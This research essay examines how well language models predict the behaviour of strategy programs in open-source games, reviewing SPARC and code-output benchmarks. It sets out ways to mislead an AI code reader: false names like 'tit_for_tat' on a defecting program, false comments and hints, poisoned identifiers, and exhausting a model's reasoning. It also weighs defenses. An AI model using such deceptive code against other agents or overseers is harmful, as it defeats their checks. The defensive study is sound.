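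The published results don't show how many errors came from misreadings and how many from unpredictable labels. If most of o4-mini's 29 errors were on programs whose label depended on chance, its accuracy on the deterministic programs may have been well above 88%. A fairer test would run each stochastic program many times, record how often it cooperates throughout, and ask the model to predict that probability.

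### Whether a correct answer shows understanding

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the ability that SPARC measures "a prerequisite capability for playing open-source games". This is a reasonable case for the benchmark, because a model that cannot predict what a program does against the simplest possible opponent has little chance of predicting what it does against a more complicated one. SPARC also gets its correct answers by running the code, so no one's opinion of a program affects the scores.

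Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner go further when they describe the results. They write that models "can understand strategic code", and their accompanying slides give an unqualified yes to the question of whether AIs can reason about such code. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) suggests a stricter standard. It distinguishes between matching how often a strategy plays each move, recognizing which strategy it is, and carrying out its conditional rule. SPARC barely tests the last of these, because conditional rules usually specify what a strategy does after a defection, and the constant cooperator never defects.

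A deterministic program can face 1,023 different records of opponent moves in ten rounds. SPARC checks the program's response to ten of them, one per round, none of which contains a defection. The library's strategies differ mainly in how they respond to records that do contain one. The following table shows how four of these strategies play against a player who defects in round 3 and otherwise cooperates.

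| Program | SPARC label | Response to the defection in round 3 | The player's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant cooperator | Cooperative | None | 32 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperative | Defects in round 4 | 29 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperative | Defects from round 4 to round 10 | 11 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperative | Defects from round 4 to round 10 | 11 |

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 points and otherwise switches. It cooperates in round 3 and gets 0, so it defects in round 4. Its opponent cooperates in that round, so it gets 5 and keeps defecting. Grim trigger never cooperates again once its opponent has defected.

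The last two programs look the same in the table, but a player who can tell them apart can recover from the mistake against win-stay, lose-shift. If the player defects again in round 4, both sides get 1 point. Win-stay, lose-shift then switches back to C, and the player who cooperates from round 5 onward finishes with 30 points. The same moves against grim trigger earn 12.

*Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) lists four qualities that people drew from tit-for-tat's success in Axelrod's tournament. A good strategy is nice, meaning it is never the first to defect. It also retaliates, forgives, and is clear enough for others to predict. SPARC's label concerns only the first quality, and only for ten rounds against one opponent. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017) used the same library to study which strategies can take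 over a population. The strong ones generally did not defect first, so SPARC would give most of them the same label, even though they retaliated with varying intensity.

One of Hutter's criteria is more relevant to a player in a program game. He calls a strategy *cooperation-inducing* if an opponent who plays as profitably as possible against it will end up cooperating. Tit-for-tat has this property when the end of the match is unknown. The constant cooperator doesn't, because the most profitable reply is to defect in every round, which earns 50 points in ten rounds. The same reply earns only 14 against tit-for-tat. A reader has to notice this difference to identify a conditional cooperator, but SPARC does not test whether they do.

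Other differences between programs don't appear within the ten-round limit. Matches in Axelrod's first tournament lasted 200 rounds, and Hutter's lasted 400. Hutter's own strategy, CooperateISO, needs at least ten rounds of data before it can abandon its cooperative opening. In matches where moves are sometimes changed by accident, it can detect that an opponent never retaliates and start to exploit that opponent. In a ten-round match without accidents, it cooperates in every round with a program that always cooperates.

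Accidents also affect matches between programs that count as cooperative. If one of two tit-for-tat programs defects by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, and the two then take turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3 until another accident breaks the cycle. A reader would have to trace the code through a defection to foresee this.

Extending the benchmark to cover such cases would be easy because the library can already run every program against every other. The same method could produce correct answers for an opponent that always defects, one that defects once, or one that defects only in the last round. Asking for the full list of moves would also make lucky guesses much rarer than with a yes-or-no question, since ten moves have 1,024 possible combinations.

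### Familiar programs from honest authors

The library is public, and researchers have written about its best-known strategies for decades. During training, models may have seen both the code and descriptions of what it does. A model that recognizes tit-for-tat can recall that it never defects first and answer "yes" without following the code. Masking does not prevent this, because the structure of the program stays the same. The obfuscated program above is still recognizable as tit-for-tat because it returns D when the last item in a list is D.

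Masking may have had little effect because models work out the answer from the code, or because they recognize the strategy even without its name. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that writing about strategies in the training data may have influenced the strategic code that models produced, but the same concern applies to the programs that models read. Small edits to familiar programs could help to tell these explanations apart. If someone changed one condition in a well-known strategy so that it defected in round 7, a model that relied on recognition would still answer "yes", while a model that followed the code would change its answer.

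A player that recognizes tit-for-tat can use everything it knows about that strategy. Many models know the classic strategies and may find it easier to cooperate by using them. But a high score on well-known programs is weak evidence of how well a model would handle a program that an opponent wrote for that particular game.

Obfuscation makes names meaningless but not misleading, unlike the tit-for-tat label on the earlier program that defects in round 10. The note in SPARC's prompt makes the task even easier by warning the model that names carry no information. An opponent would give no such warning, and measuring the risk of being misled requires experiments with deceptive names and comments. The programmers who wrote the library's strategies also had no reason to hide their programs' behavior from a language model. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's repeated games, by contrast, some agents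 had instructions to mislead their opponents through the logic or presentation of their code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list several limitations of their paper as a whole. They studied only two-player games, although real interactions may involve more participants and hidden information. They assumed that each player sees the other's complete source code, which may be more than players see in practice. They did not use formal verification, even though they study these games partly because programs can be verified.

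All twelve models date from 2024 or 2025, and no SPARC results for 2026 models appear to have been published. Newer models may score considerably higher, but we can't tell from the existing scores how much higher or on which programs. Testing them would be cheap, since all the experiments in the paper together cost less than $50 in model access. If a new run listed each program's label and each model's answer, readers could also calculate the constant-answer score and the split between false trust and false suspicion.

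## Tests of predicting what ordinary code returns

SPARC covers only game strategies and only models from 2024 and 2025. Tests of language models on ordinary code are far more common and include models from 2026. In these tests, a model sees a program and an input and must state what the program returns, without running it. Predicting an opponent program's move is the same task, called output prediction, with the record of moves so far as the input and C or D as the output. A ten-round match takes ten such predictions, and a mistake in one round can put a wrong move in the input for every later round.

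### From short functions to whole software projects

*CRUXEval* (2024) set the pattern for these tests. It contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, generated by the model Code Llama 34B. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), a filter removed functions that needed complex arithmetic or many steps. Even so, the best open models of the time predicted only 44% of the outputs correctly.

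Models that reason before answering now get nearly all such functions right. *CWM* reports that Meta's CWM scored 94.3% on CRUXEval's output task. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TREAT*, built a similar test from problems on two programming-practice websites. Their scores combine output prediction with the reverse task of naming an input that produces a given output. o4-mini scored 98.1% and GPT-5 scored 97.8%, while GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 57.7%. But o4-mini scored only 88% on SPARC, so a near-perfect score on short functions doesn't guarantee one on strategy programs.

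Models score lower on longer runs. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, built 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contests. Each case has four questions. In two, the model predicts the program's final output, once for an input that gives a short run and once for an input that gives a longer one. In the other two, it predicts the values of certain variables during the longer run, at a point inside a loop and just after the loop ends. In one case, a loop makes 5 passes during the short run and 1,002 during the longer one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

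| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables inside loop | Variables after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |

As in SPARC, models do far better when they reason before answering. Even then, they failed almost every question about one long routine from NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. Thirty of the cases use this routine. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 6 of the 120 questions about it, and no other model got any right.

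Scores also fall when the relevant code is spread over many files. In *RepoReasoner*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took tests from real Python projects, hid the expected results and asked models to fill them in. DeepSeek-R1, the best of seven models, got 69.1% right on its first answer, even when given exactly the files each test uses. In *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?*, Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) asked models 480 questions about runs of 12 large Python projects. The models could open any file but not run anything. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 37.7% correctly.

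An opponent program is usually much smaller than these projects. The median question in Taherkhani and colleagues' benchmark concerns a run of nearly 4,000 executed lines in 28 functions, and an answer is marked correct only if every part matches the recorded run. This strict scoring explains little of the failure. The researchers inspected GPT-5.4's 299 wrong answers and attributed only 7% to formatting or small slips.

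### Where models go wrong

Taherkhani and colleagues also sorted their questions by the kind of behavior involved. These are GPT-5.4's results for questions about a single test.

| What the model has to state | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The path through one function | 23 | 69.6% |
| Errors that the program raises or handles | 28 | 64.3% |
| The values of variables and objects | 106 | 48.1% |
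| How loops run | 14 | 28.6% |
| Calls from one function to another | 78 | 25.6% |
| Which assignment supplied each value | 59 | 6.8% |

Miscounts and boundary mistakes matter most for a program like the tit-for-tat that defects in round 10. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) gave four reasoning models 427 short programs, each with ten valid inputs, five typical and five extreme, such as an empty string or the longest input allowed. The models got about 6% of the typical inputs wrong and about 11% of the extreme ones. In a program game, the extreme inputs include the empty record in round 1 and the longest record in the last round, where a program's author has good reason to make it defect.

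Abdollahi and colleagues then read the models' reasoning to find the causes of the errors. By their counts, about 48% were mistakes in computation, which include arithmetic errors and miscounted lists. One model counted 96 items in a list of 100. Another 9% were mistakes in selecting items from a list or in the direction of a loop. One model expected eleven passes through a loop that never runs. Wrongly evaluated `if` and loop conditions made up 6% of the errors, or about 0.5% of all answers on valid inputs. Strategy programs tend to contain little difficult arithmetic, so models may make fewer computation errors on them, but many strategies depend on counting moves. The researchers do not report accuracy separately for boundary comparisons such as `> 8` against `>= 8`.

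The order of conditions can also change what a program does. Suppose that `add_strike` adds 1 to a stored count and returns the new total:

```
if opp_history[-1:] == ["D"] and self.add_strike() > 2:
    return "D"
return "C"
```

Python checks the left side of `and` first and skips the right side if the left is false (short-circuit evaluation). The count therefore rises only after the opponent defects, and the program forgives two defections before it punishes. A reader that overlooks this will think the count rises every round. If the opponent defects once, in round 5, that reader expects a count of 6 and a punishment in round 6. The actual count is 1, so the program cooperates and the reader's prediction is a false suspicion. Swapping the two sides of `and` would make the prediction correct.

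Neither Abdollahi and colleagues' nine error categories nor Taherkhani and colleagues' question types isolate short-circuit evaluation or the order of conditions. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) provides the nearest evidence. It rewrites programs in five ways that don't change what they do, including swapping the two branches of an if-else statement. The effects vary widely by model and rewrite, and one rewrite cut Gemini 3's score from 100.0% to 68.1%. Some models predicted the output correctly only after a rewrite. The models' answers therefore depended partly on how the code was written, but these tests don't measure accuracy on programs where changing the order alters the result.

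Many strategies store information between rounds, such as whether the opponent has ever defected. The closest figures on tracking such information are GPT-5.4's score of 48.1% on the values of variables and objects, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score of roughly 65% on variables in long runs. Taherkhani and colleagues found that a model could follow the right path through the code and still report the wrong values, such as a variable's value from an earlier pass through a loop. Neither study reports how well models track values that persist from one call to the next.

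A program can also inherit most of its code from another class and replace a single method, so the reader has to work out which version of each method runs. GPT-5.4 scored 25.6% on questions about calls between functions, which include this kind of question as well as ones about call order and recursion. Wang and colleagues say that inheritance mix-ups cause some wrong answers, but they don't say how common these mix-ups are.

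Most of these tests leave out randomness because each question needs one correct answer. Chen and colleagues removed two programs whose output varied between runs. SPARC includes random programs, and models did worse on them, but some of its labels may depend on chance.

A program with few branches isn't necessarily easier to predict. In Abdollahi and colleagues' test, the programs that models got wrong had fewer branches on average than those they got right. Chen and colleagues found no consistent relation between branching and errors. Limiting players to programs with few branches may therefore do little to make their programs easier to predict.

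### How errors accumulate

If a reader traces each step correctly with probability 0.99 and its errors are independent, it traces all n steps correctly with probability 0.99ⁿ. That is about 90% for 10 steps, 61% for 50 and 13% for 200, the length of a match in Axelrod's first tournament.

Chen and colleagues found that models made more errors on inputs that made a program run longer. They compared 2,397 pairs of answers, each from the same model reading the same Python program with one input that gave a short run and one that gave a long run. In 528 pairs, the model was right on the short run and wrong on the long one. The reverse happened in 147. For models with reasoning switched on, the counts were 339 and 26. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of run length, because the inputs that gave longer runs could also change which branches ran, how large the numbers were and how long the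 answers had to be.

However, errors do not accumulate as the formula predicts. If errors were independent, doubling the number of steps would more than double the odds of a wrong answer. When Chen and colleagues compared programs within each type of question, the odds rose by only about 5% per doubling (95% confidence interval −1% to 11%). This analysis was exploratory and compared different programs, some of which may be easier per step than others.

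One reason is that a model may recognize the algorithm or find a formula for the result instead of tracing every step. For example, a reader can predict 200 rounds of tit-for-tat against a constant cooperator without tracing any of them, because tit-for-tat never defects first.

Mistakes also depend on each other. A reader that misunderstands a condition will probably misapply it every time it comes up, so it may get many rounds wrong or none. The effect of a single mistake depends on how long a past move affects the program's play. If the opponent program is grim trigger, which never cooperates again after a defection, a reader that overlooks a defection against it in round 3 gets all seven remaining rounds wrong. With tit-for-tat, which responds only to the latest move, the same oversight makes only the round 4 prediction wrong.

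Some mistakes don't change the predicted move. If a program defects once a count exceeds 8, a model that miscounts 5 as 4 still correctly predicts cooperation. Multiplying a per-step score to estimate accuracy in a long match would therefore be misleading.

### Training on records of execution

Most models learn about code mainly from its text. To train CWM, the Meta team also ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded their local variables line by line. CWM learned to predict from the source code which line runs next and what values the variables have at that point. The team also had another model rewrite many of these records as explanations in ordinary language, hoping the skill would carry over to other kinds of reasoning.

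Chen and colleagues cite a comparison from this work that isolates the effect of the records. Adding the Python records to the training of a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, raised its score on CRUXEval's output task from 44.6% to 73.9%. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software, barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%. Training of this kind could therefore make a model much better at predicting an opponent's moves without making it better at other programming work, such as writing a counter-program.

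The recordings leave out global variables and any effects outside the program, so they wouldn't show the past defections that a strategy stores in a global variable. CWM's high score on short functions doesn't measure how well it would predict what such a strategy does.

### Noticing a one-token change

Changing one symbol can turn a program that cooperates into one that defects. Software testers make such changes deliberately to check whether their tests detect them, and call each changed program a mutant. Some mutants behave exactly like the original. Deciding whether a mutant does so is similar to deciding whether an opponent's program is tit-for-tat.

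*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) examines cases that models misjudged. In 33 of them, the change replaced one comparison with another that is true for many of the same values. For example, `len(opp_history) > 8` and `len(opp_history) >= 8` differ only when the record holds exactly eight moves. In the earlier program, that change would add a defection in round 9. Only 4 errors involved replacing a comparison with its exact opposite, such as `<= 8`, which would make the same program defect in rounds 1 to 9. These are error counts, not error rates, so the difference may arise because models were given fewer changes of the second kind.

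Another 37 errors mainly involved C operators that change a variable in the same expression that uses its value. `i++` gives the old value of `i` and then adds 1, whereas `++i` adds 1 first, so confusing the two makes a count wrong by one.

Models also overlook faults when they judge a single program against a description. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examines cases where models accepted incorrect functions. In 37% of them, the model missed wrong behavior in the code itself, and in another 32% it didn't know about other code that the function needed to use. A model that checks an author's claim that a program plays tit-for-tat could wrongly accept the claim in the same way.

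### Choosing which inputs to check

Output-prediction tests supply the input, but in a program game a model has to decide which of the many possible records of play to check. CRUXEval's second task is closer to this because the model must find an input that leads to a given output, just as it might look for a record that makes an opponent program defect. The best open models in 2024 found such inputs for 47% of CRUXEval's short functions. Gao and colleagues' combined scores of about 98% suggest that reasoning models can now do this for short functions too.

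A correct prediction on one input is also weak evidence that a model will be right on another. In 28% of the pairs of runs that Chen and colleagues tested, a model got one run of a program right and the other wrong. Taherkhani and colleagues changed the inputs in questions that GPT-5.4 had answered correctly, and its score fell from 100% to 43.1%. Part of this fall was inevitable, because they started from questions it got right and used its answers to guide the changes. But the scores of two models that were not used to guide the changes also fell, from 47–48% to 24.1%.

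The programs in these tests also come from people who wanted working code, or from a model asked to generate simple functions, so none were written to mislead. Someone writing an opponent program can look for inputs on which the predicting model fails. A model that correctly predicts a program's move for 99% of the 1,023 records that can arise in a ten-round match still gets about ten of them wrong. A programmer with access to the same model could keep revising the program until one of those mistakes concealed a defection on a record that is likely to occur in play.

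## Experiments with misleading names and comments

In most programs, names and comments don't affect what the code does, so an author can choose them to make a program look more cooperative than it is. The program that defects in round 10 could start with any of these lines, provided the author changes the names consistently throughout:

| Kind of name | First line of the program |
|---|---|
| Informative | `def defect_in_last_round(my_history, opp_history):` |
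| Neutral | `def func0(var0, var1):` |
| Misleading | `def tit_for_tat(my_history, opp_history):` |

Against a constant cooperator, all three versions play C nine times and then D, so a reader that works only from the code makes the same prediction for each. If a model predicts the neutral version correctly but not the misleading one, the false name caused the error. If it fails on the neutral version, it needed an informative name. Researchers use this comparison to measure how much models rely on the words in a program, because only the words differ between versions.

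### Names borrowed from another program

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) ran a series of such experiments, called Face/Off. Most of them used 600 functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of public code with written descriptions. The neutral version of each function has placeholder names such as `func0` and `var1`. The misleading version takes its names from another function chosen at random. The researchers checked that only the names had changed.

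In the test most like evaluating an opponent program, a model received one function and two descriptions, one of that function and one of the donor, and had to choose the description that fit the code. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98 | 98.98 | 76.11 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98 | 98.63 | 78.66 |
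| Llama 3 (70B) | 98.63 | 98.63 | 73.27 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.84 | 81.35 | 52.39 |

The first three models did about as well with neutral names as with the original ones, so they could find the answer in the code. With misleading names, they chose the donor's description for 21% to 27% of the functions. GPT-3.5 Turbo did little better than chance. Because the test has only two options, every wrong answer is the donor's description, so an error alone doesn't show that the false name misled the model. The evidence that the false names did mislead the models is that three of the four made almost no extra errors with neutral names.

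Errors also moved toward the donor when the models could answer more freely. Their one-sentence summaries of a function resembled the donor's description more than an unrelated one, although the correct description was still the closest match. In another test, models had to complete a partly written function, and misleading names reduced the share of working completions by 17% to 34%, depending on the model. In one case, the function computed the average distance of a list of numbers from their mean. After the researchers gave it names such as `even_odd_count`, GPT-3.5 Turbo completed it with code that counts even and odd numbers.

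False names can also make a model reject a true description. When GPT-4o-mini had to judge whether one description matched the code, it accepted 76.5% of the correct descriptions with the original names and only 39.2% with misleading ones. In a program game, a model could likewise wrongly suspect an honest author who names a conditional cooperator badly. Llama 3 also made the opposite error, accepting 18% of the wrong descriptions with misleading names and none with the original names.

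The function's name seems to matter most. When Shen and colleagues replaced one name at a time, replacing the function's name lowered the quality of summaries more than replacing the name of a parameter or variable, even though the function's name usually appears only once. In the round-10 program, the function's name is the false label `tit_for_tat`.

The researchers showed models examples of altered names with correct answers, or told them that names might be false and that they should substitute neutral ones before answering. These prompts improved several summary scores, but none raised them to the level reached with the original names. The researchers also further trained three smaller models on code with neutral names. For one of them, CodeT5, this raised the summary score from 11.7 to 15.0 on misleading names but lowered it from 22.6 to 20.9 on the original names.

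### When the answer is easy to find in the code

In one of Shen and colleagues' tests, misleading names caused no statistically significant change in the scores of any of the three models tested. The models had to state the type of a variable, such as number, text or list. The test used 317 variables whose type follows from nearby code. For example, if a program contains `x = []`, then `x` holds a list whatever it is named. Llama 3.1 (70B) scored 90.2% with the original names and 87.4% with misleading ones, while GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% and 84.9%.

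Shen and colleagues conclude that names matter less when a model can recover the answer from local code. The size of the change may also matter, because this test altered only one name at a time, whereas the tests of choosing a description and completing a function altered all eligible names.

An opponent program's move usually follows from its code too, but a reader may have to trace ten rounds to find it, and may rely on a name like `tit_for_tat` instead. The type test is therefore only weak evidence that misleading names won't cause errors in program games. Face/Off tested only non-reasoning models from 2024 or earlier, so the experiments are better evidence of how false names cause errors than of how often current models make them.

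### False comments, messages and hints

Output prediction is a stricter test, because the code and input determine the answer but the model has to work it out. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025) added false text to the programs in 1,279 output-prediction questions, 800 from CRUXEval and 479 from LiveCodeBench, whose programs are people's solutions to coding problems. GPT-4o wrote the false statements, and the researchers checked that they were false. They also ran every altered program to confirm that it still worked. An earlier version of the paper, *CODECRASH* by Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), gives detailed results for 17 models.

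The table shows the average fall in score for each kind of text, as a percentage of the score on clean code. A fall of 25% would take a score from 80 to 60. The examples are invented to show how each kind of text might look in the round-10 program.

| Added text | Invented example | Answering immediately | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comment that contradicts the code | `# this condition is never true` | 24.1% | 14.9% |
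| A print statement with a false message | `print("copying opponent")` | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| A false hint about the output | `# returns "C" in round 10` | 19.7% | 6.2% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped most against false hints, probably because a model that traces the code can check the claimed result. It helped least against print statements, which are part of the running program. The models tended to work the messages in these statements into their reasoning. The paper's main figure, an average fall of 23.2% for immediate answers, also includes the effect of changes to the code's structure, such as added code that never runs.

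Neutral renaming reduced accuracy less than false text did. It lowered the accuracy of immediate answers by 2.4 percentage points on CRUXEval, where every function is already named `f`, and by 8.2 points on LiveCodeBench, where the original names are meaningful.

The models also differed in what misled them. On LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7 points to false comments and 32 to false hints when it answered immediately. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 34 points to false comments and 13 to false hints. An opponent who knows which model will read the program could therefore choose the kind of text that misleads that model most.

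Telling DeepSeek-V3 to ignore comments recovered about half of the accuracy lost to false comments when the model reasoned step by step, but little when it answered immediately. On LiveCodeBench, false comments reduced the accuracy of its immediate answers from 67.8% to 39.7%, and the instruction raised it only to 41.8%. With step-by-step reasoning, the model scored 92.1% on clean code, 70.2% with false comments, and 82.1% with false comments and the instruction.

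False comments did not hurt models on the reverse task of finding an input that produces a given output. Models that answered immediately did slightly better with them. Lam and colleagues don't attribute this to better understanding, because several inputs can be correct and a false comment that dismisses part of the code can lead a model to a simple input that happens to work. False hints still lowered scores on this task by an average of 20%. A model searching for a record of play on which an opponent program defects could go wrong in the same way if a comment claims that no such record exists.

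### Reasoning models

Lam and colleagues also tested three reasoning models. These are the results for false hints on LiveCodeBench, with the average reasoning length in tokens.

| Model | Score, clean code | Score, false hints | Tokens, clean code | Tokens, false hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 906 | 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0 | 97.9 | 1,518 | 3,713 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0 | 79.3 | 240 | 330 |
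| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0 | 71.6 | 1,084 | 3,767 |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B still got almost everything right, but they needed more than twice as much reasoning. o3-mini's accuracy fell more at a higher effort setting, so extra reasoning does not always protect a model from misleading names and comments.

On 4 of the 479 questions, QwQ-32B wrote more than 32,000 tokens. Lam and colleagues describe a failure they call "Reasoning Collapse", in which the model computed the correct output, repeatedly rechecked it because it conflicted with the hint, and ended by writing "Hmm" over 12,000 times. This was rare, but it suggests another way to exploit a reader in a program game. If a player cooperates by default whenever its reader runs out of time, an opponent can gain by causing that to happen.

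In *TREAT*, Gao and colleagues made the same kinds of changes to their own problems and tested newer models. The table gives each model's score on clean code and the relative change after each kind of false text. All the models except GPT-4.1 reasoned before answering.

| Model | Clean code | False comments | False print statements | False hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.5% |
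| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | −0.5% | −0.5% | −1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.7 | −2.5% | −7.1% | −7.6% |
| o4-mini | 99.0 | −13.6% | −1.5% | −6.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.6 | −27.6% | −10.8% | −8.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.8 | −30.5% | −27.4% | −20.7% |

False text had almost no effect on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so not all language models are vulnerable to it. But a model's accuracy on clean code does not predict its vulnerability well. Qwen3-235B scored 97.6% on clean code, and false comments cut its score by more than a quarter. The problems were also easy for the best models, which got nearly all of them right. Even these models might rely more on the text when the code is harder to trace, as in the long runs and large projects of the previous section.

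### Removing a cue and planting a false one

These losses look much larger than the effect of obfuscation on SPARC, where the strongest models lost only a few points when all names became meaningless. Obfuscation only removes information, so a model that can follow the code still reaches the right answer, whereas a false name or comment gives it a reason to prefer a particular wrong one. When answering immediately, GPT-4.1 lost 0.4 points on SPARC to meaningless names, but false comments lowered its score in *TREAT* by 30.5%.

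SPARC and *TREAT* use different programs, so part of this contrast may come from the programs. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) tested neutral and misleading names on the same 20 output-prediction tasks in Python and JavaScript, and compared small models with 50 computer science students from an earlier study. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

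| Reader | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| Most experienced students | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 |

Neutral names barely changed the scores of the two best models, but misleading names lowered each score by 10 to 12 points. The other five models scored below 25% in every version, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of names. Even the best model has only 7 billion parameters, far fewer than a serious player would probably use.

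The students' average barely changed. The most experienced group did better with misleading names, and Le and colleagues suggest that experts rely less on names and more on the structure of the code. However, the group's 55.6% accuracy is consistent with 15 correct answers out of 27, so the improvement could be due to chance.

In other studies that Shen and colleagues cite, misleading code did fool people. Programmers looked for "beacons", familiar pieces of code that suggest what a program does, and formed false first impressions when the beacons were misleading. Informative names can also help people find mistakes faster. The students had to give an exact output for a given input, which may have led them to trace the code. Someone who skims a program to judge its general character could be easier to mislead.

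Experiments with false text are more relevant than SPARC to a player worried about a hostile opponent. Someone who wants a defecting program to pass as cooperative gains more from the name `tit_for_tat` than from `func0`. The hints in *CodeCrash* are closest to this situation because they are plausible but false claims about the result the reader has to predict.

Even those experiments may understate what a determined opponent could do. Face/Off's false names come from a random function and often clash with the code, while the false comments in *CodeCrash* are deliberately generic. An opponent can instead choose names that fit every line except the one that matters, just as `tit_for_tat` accurately describes the round-10 program until the last round. But a reader in a game knows that an opponent wrote the program and can be suspicious from the start. None of these experiments used strategy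 programs, so it is uncertain how far the measured losses would carry over.

### Stripping comments and renaming everything

An obvious defense is to give the reader a cleaned copy of the opponent's program. A software tool can parse the code, delete the comments and replace every local name with a placeholder. The round-10 program then looks like this:

```
def func0(var0, var1):
    if len(var1) > 8:
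        return "D"
    if len(var1) == 0:
        return "C"
    return var1[-1]
```

Deleting comments works better than asking a model to ignore them. The clean programs in *CodeCrash* had already gone through a parser that removes comments, so DeepSeek-V3's 92.1% on clean code is also its score with comments deleted. It scored 82.1% when the comments were left in and it was told to ignore them. However, deleting comments also removes any honest explanation the author wrote.

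Renaming can lower scores more, because accurate names carry useful information. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2022) measured this for an older model that suggested names for functions. Replacing all the names in the code with placeholders lowered its score by 13% for Java and 30% for Python. Neutral renaming lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on LiveCodeBench by 17 points when the model answered immediately.

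Neutral renaming seems to lower accuracy only slightly for stronger models that reason before answering. On SPARC, obfuscation barely lowered GPT-4.1's score when the model reasoned step by step. In *TREAT*, GPT-5's score did not fall even when neutral renaming was combined with rewritten conditions and useless added code. Shen and colleagues nonetheless warn that their results don't show that renaming is a generally beneficial safeguard. A player could also have the model make one prediction from the original program and another from the cleaned copy. If the two predictions differ, the wording has probably influenced one of them, and the player can examine the program more closely.

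A mechanical tool is safer than another language model for renaming identifiers. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) studied how Claude Opus 4.6 turns deliberately obscured code back into readable code. When the obscured code contained wrong but plausible names, the model kept them in its reconstruction. A second model reading the reconstruction would then see the false names in code that looked cleaned up.

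In program games, some programs, such as Tennenholtz's exact-copy program, compare or search source code as text, so they could behave differently if the players ran the renamed copies. The renamed copy should therefore be used only for reading, and the reader also needs the original text to predict the result of any comparison between the programs.

Cleaning also leaves some misleading text in place, such as messages in print statements, which a parser does not treat as comments. A tool could delete statements that only print a fixed message, but a programmer could move the same message into a string that the program uses. Strings can also contain instructions addressed to the model, which is a different kind of attack. Names of functions defined outside the program stay too, because the tool can't simply rename them. Models use these names. When Shen and colleagues moved them out of the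 places where the code uses them, GPT-4o-mini's score for matching code to descriptions fell from 79.3% to 75.5%.

None of this cleaning changes a hidden branch. The renamed program above is no longer labeled as tit-for-tat, but it still defects in round 10.

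## Code written to fool human readers

Two collections of real code show that programmers who set out to deceive can go beyond the random names in *Face/Off* and the generic comments in *CodeCrash*. The first contains entries to contests for writing programs that look harmless but misbehave. The second contains smart contracts that took money from people who thought they had found a flaw in them. In both cases, the readers were people, not language models.

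### Contests for innocent-looking code

Entrants in Daniel Horn's 2004 Obfuscated V Contest had to write a simple program that counted votes correctly except on election day. The Underhanded C Contest's *FAQ* cites Horn's contest as its inspiration and notes that a program that fails on only one day will pass its tests. The date triggers the miscount, just as the length of the record is the trigger in the program that defects in round 10.

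Scott Craver, a professor at Binghamton University, started the Underhanded C Contest in 2005. Each contest sets a small task, and entrants write a C program that does it correctly except under special conditions. According to the scoring rules in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016), entries earn more points if the code is short and readable, and if the bug looks like an honest mistake once found. Tricks of perception, such as writing the letter `l` for the digit `1`, count as much as technical ones. Entrants explain their trick in a separate file, so the judges can first read the code without help.

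A similar contest began in 2017 for Solidity, a language for smart contracts, which are programs on the Ethereum blockchain that can hold and pay out digital money. The rules, reposted to a mailing list by Stalder (2017) in *Underhanded Solidity Coding Contest*, favor short, clean code because anyone can hide a flaw in a long, messy program. They also warn that low-level code without a clear purpose will look suspicious.

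The contests therefore select for disguises that survive a careful reading. The published winners are the best of many attempts (over 40 in the 2015 C contest), so they show that careful readers can be fooled but don't measure how often this happens. Bannet, Price and colleagues (2004) similarly found in *Hack-a-Vote* that bugs in electronic voting software were easy to introduce and hard to detect in an audit.

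### How three winning entries worked

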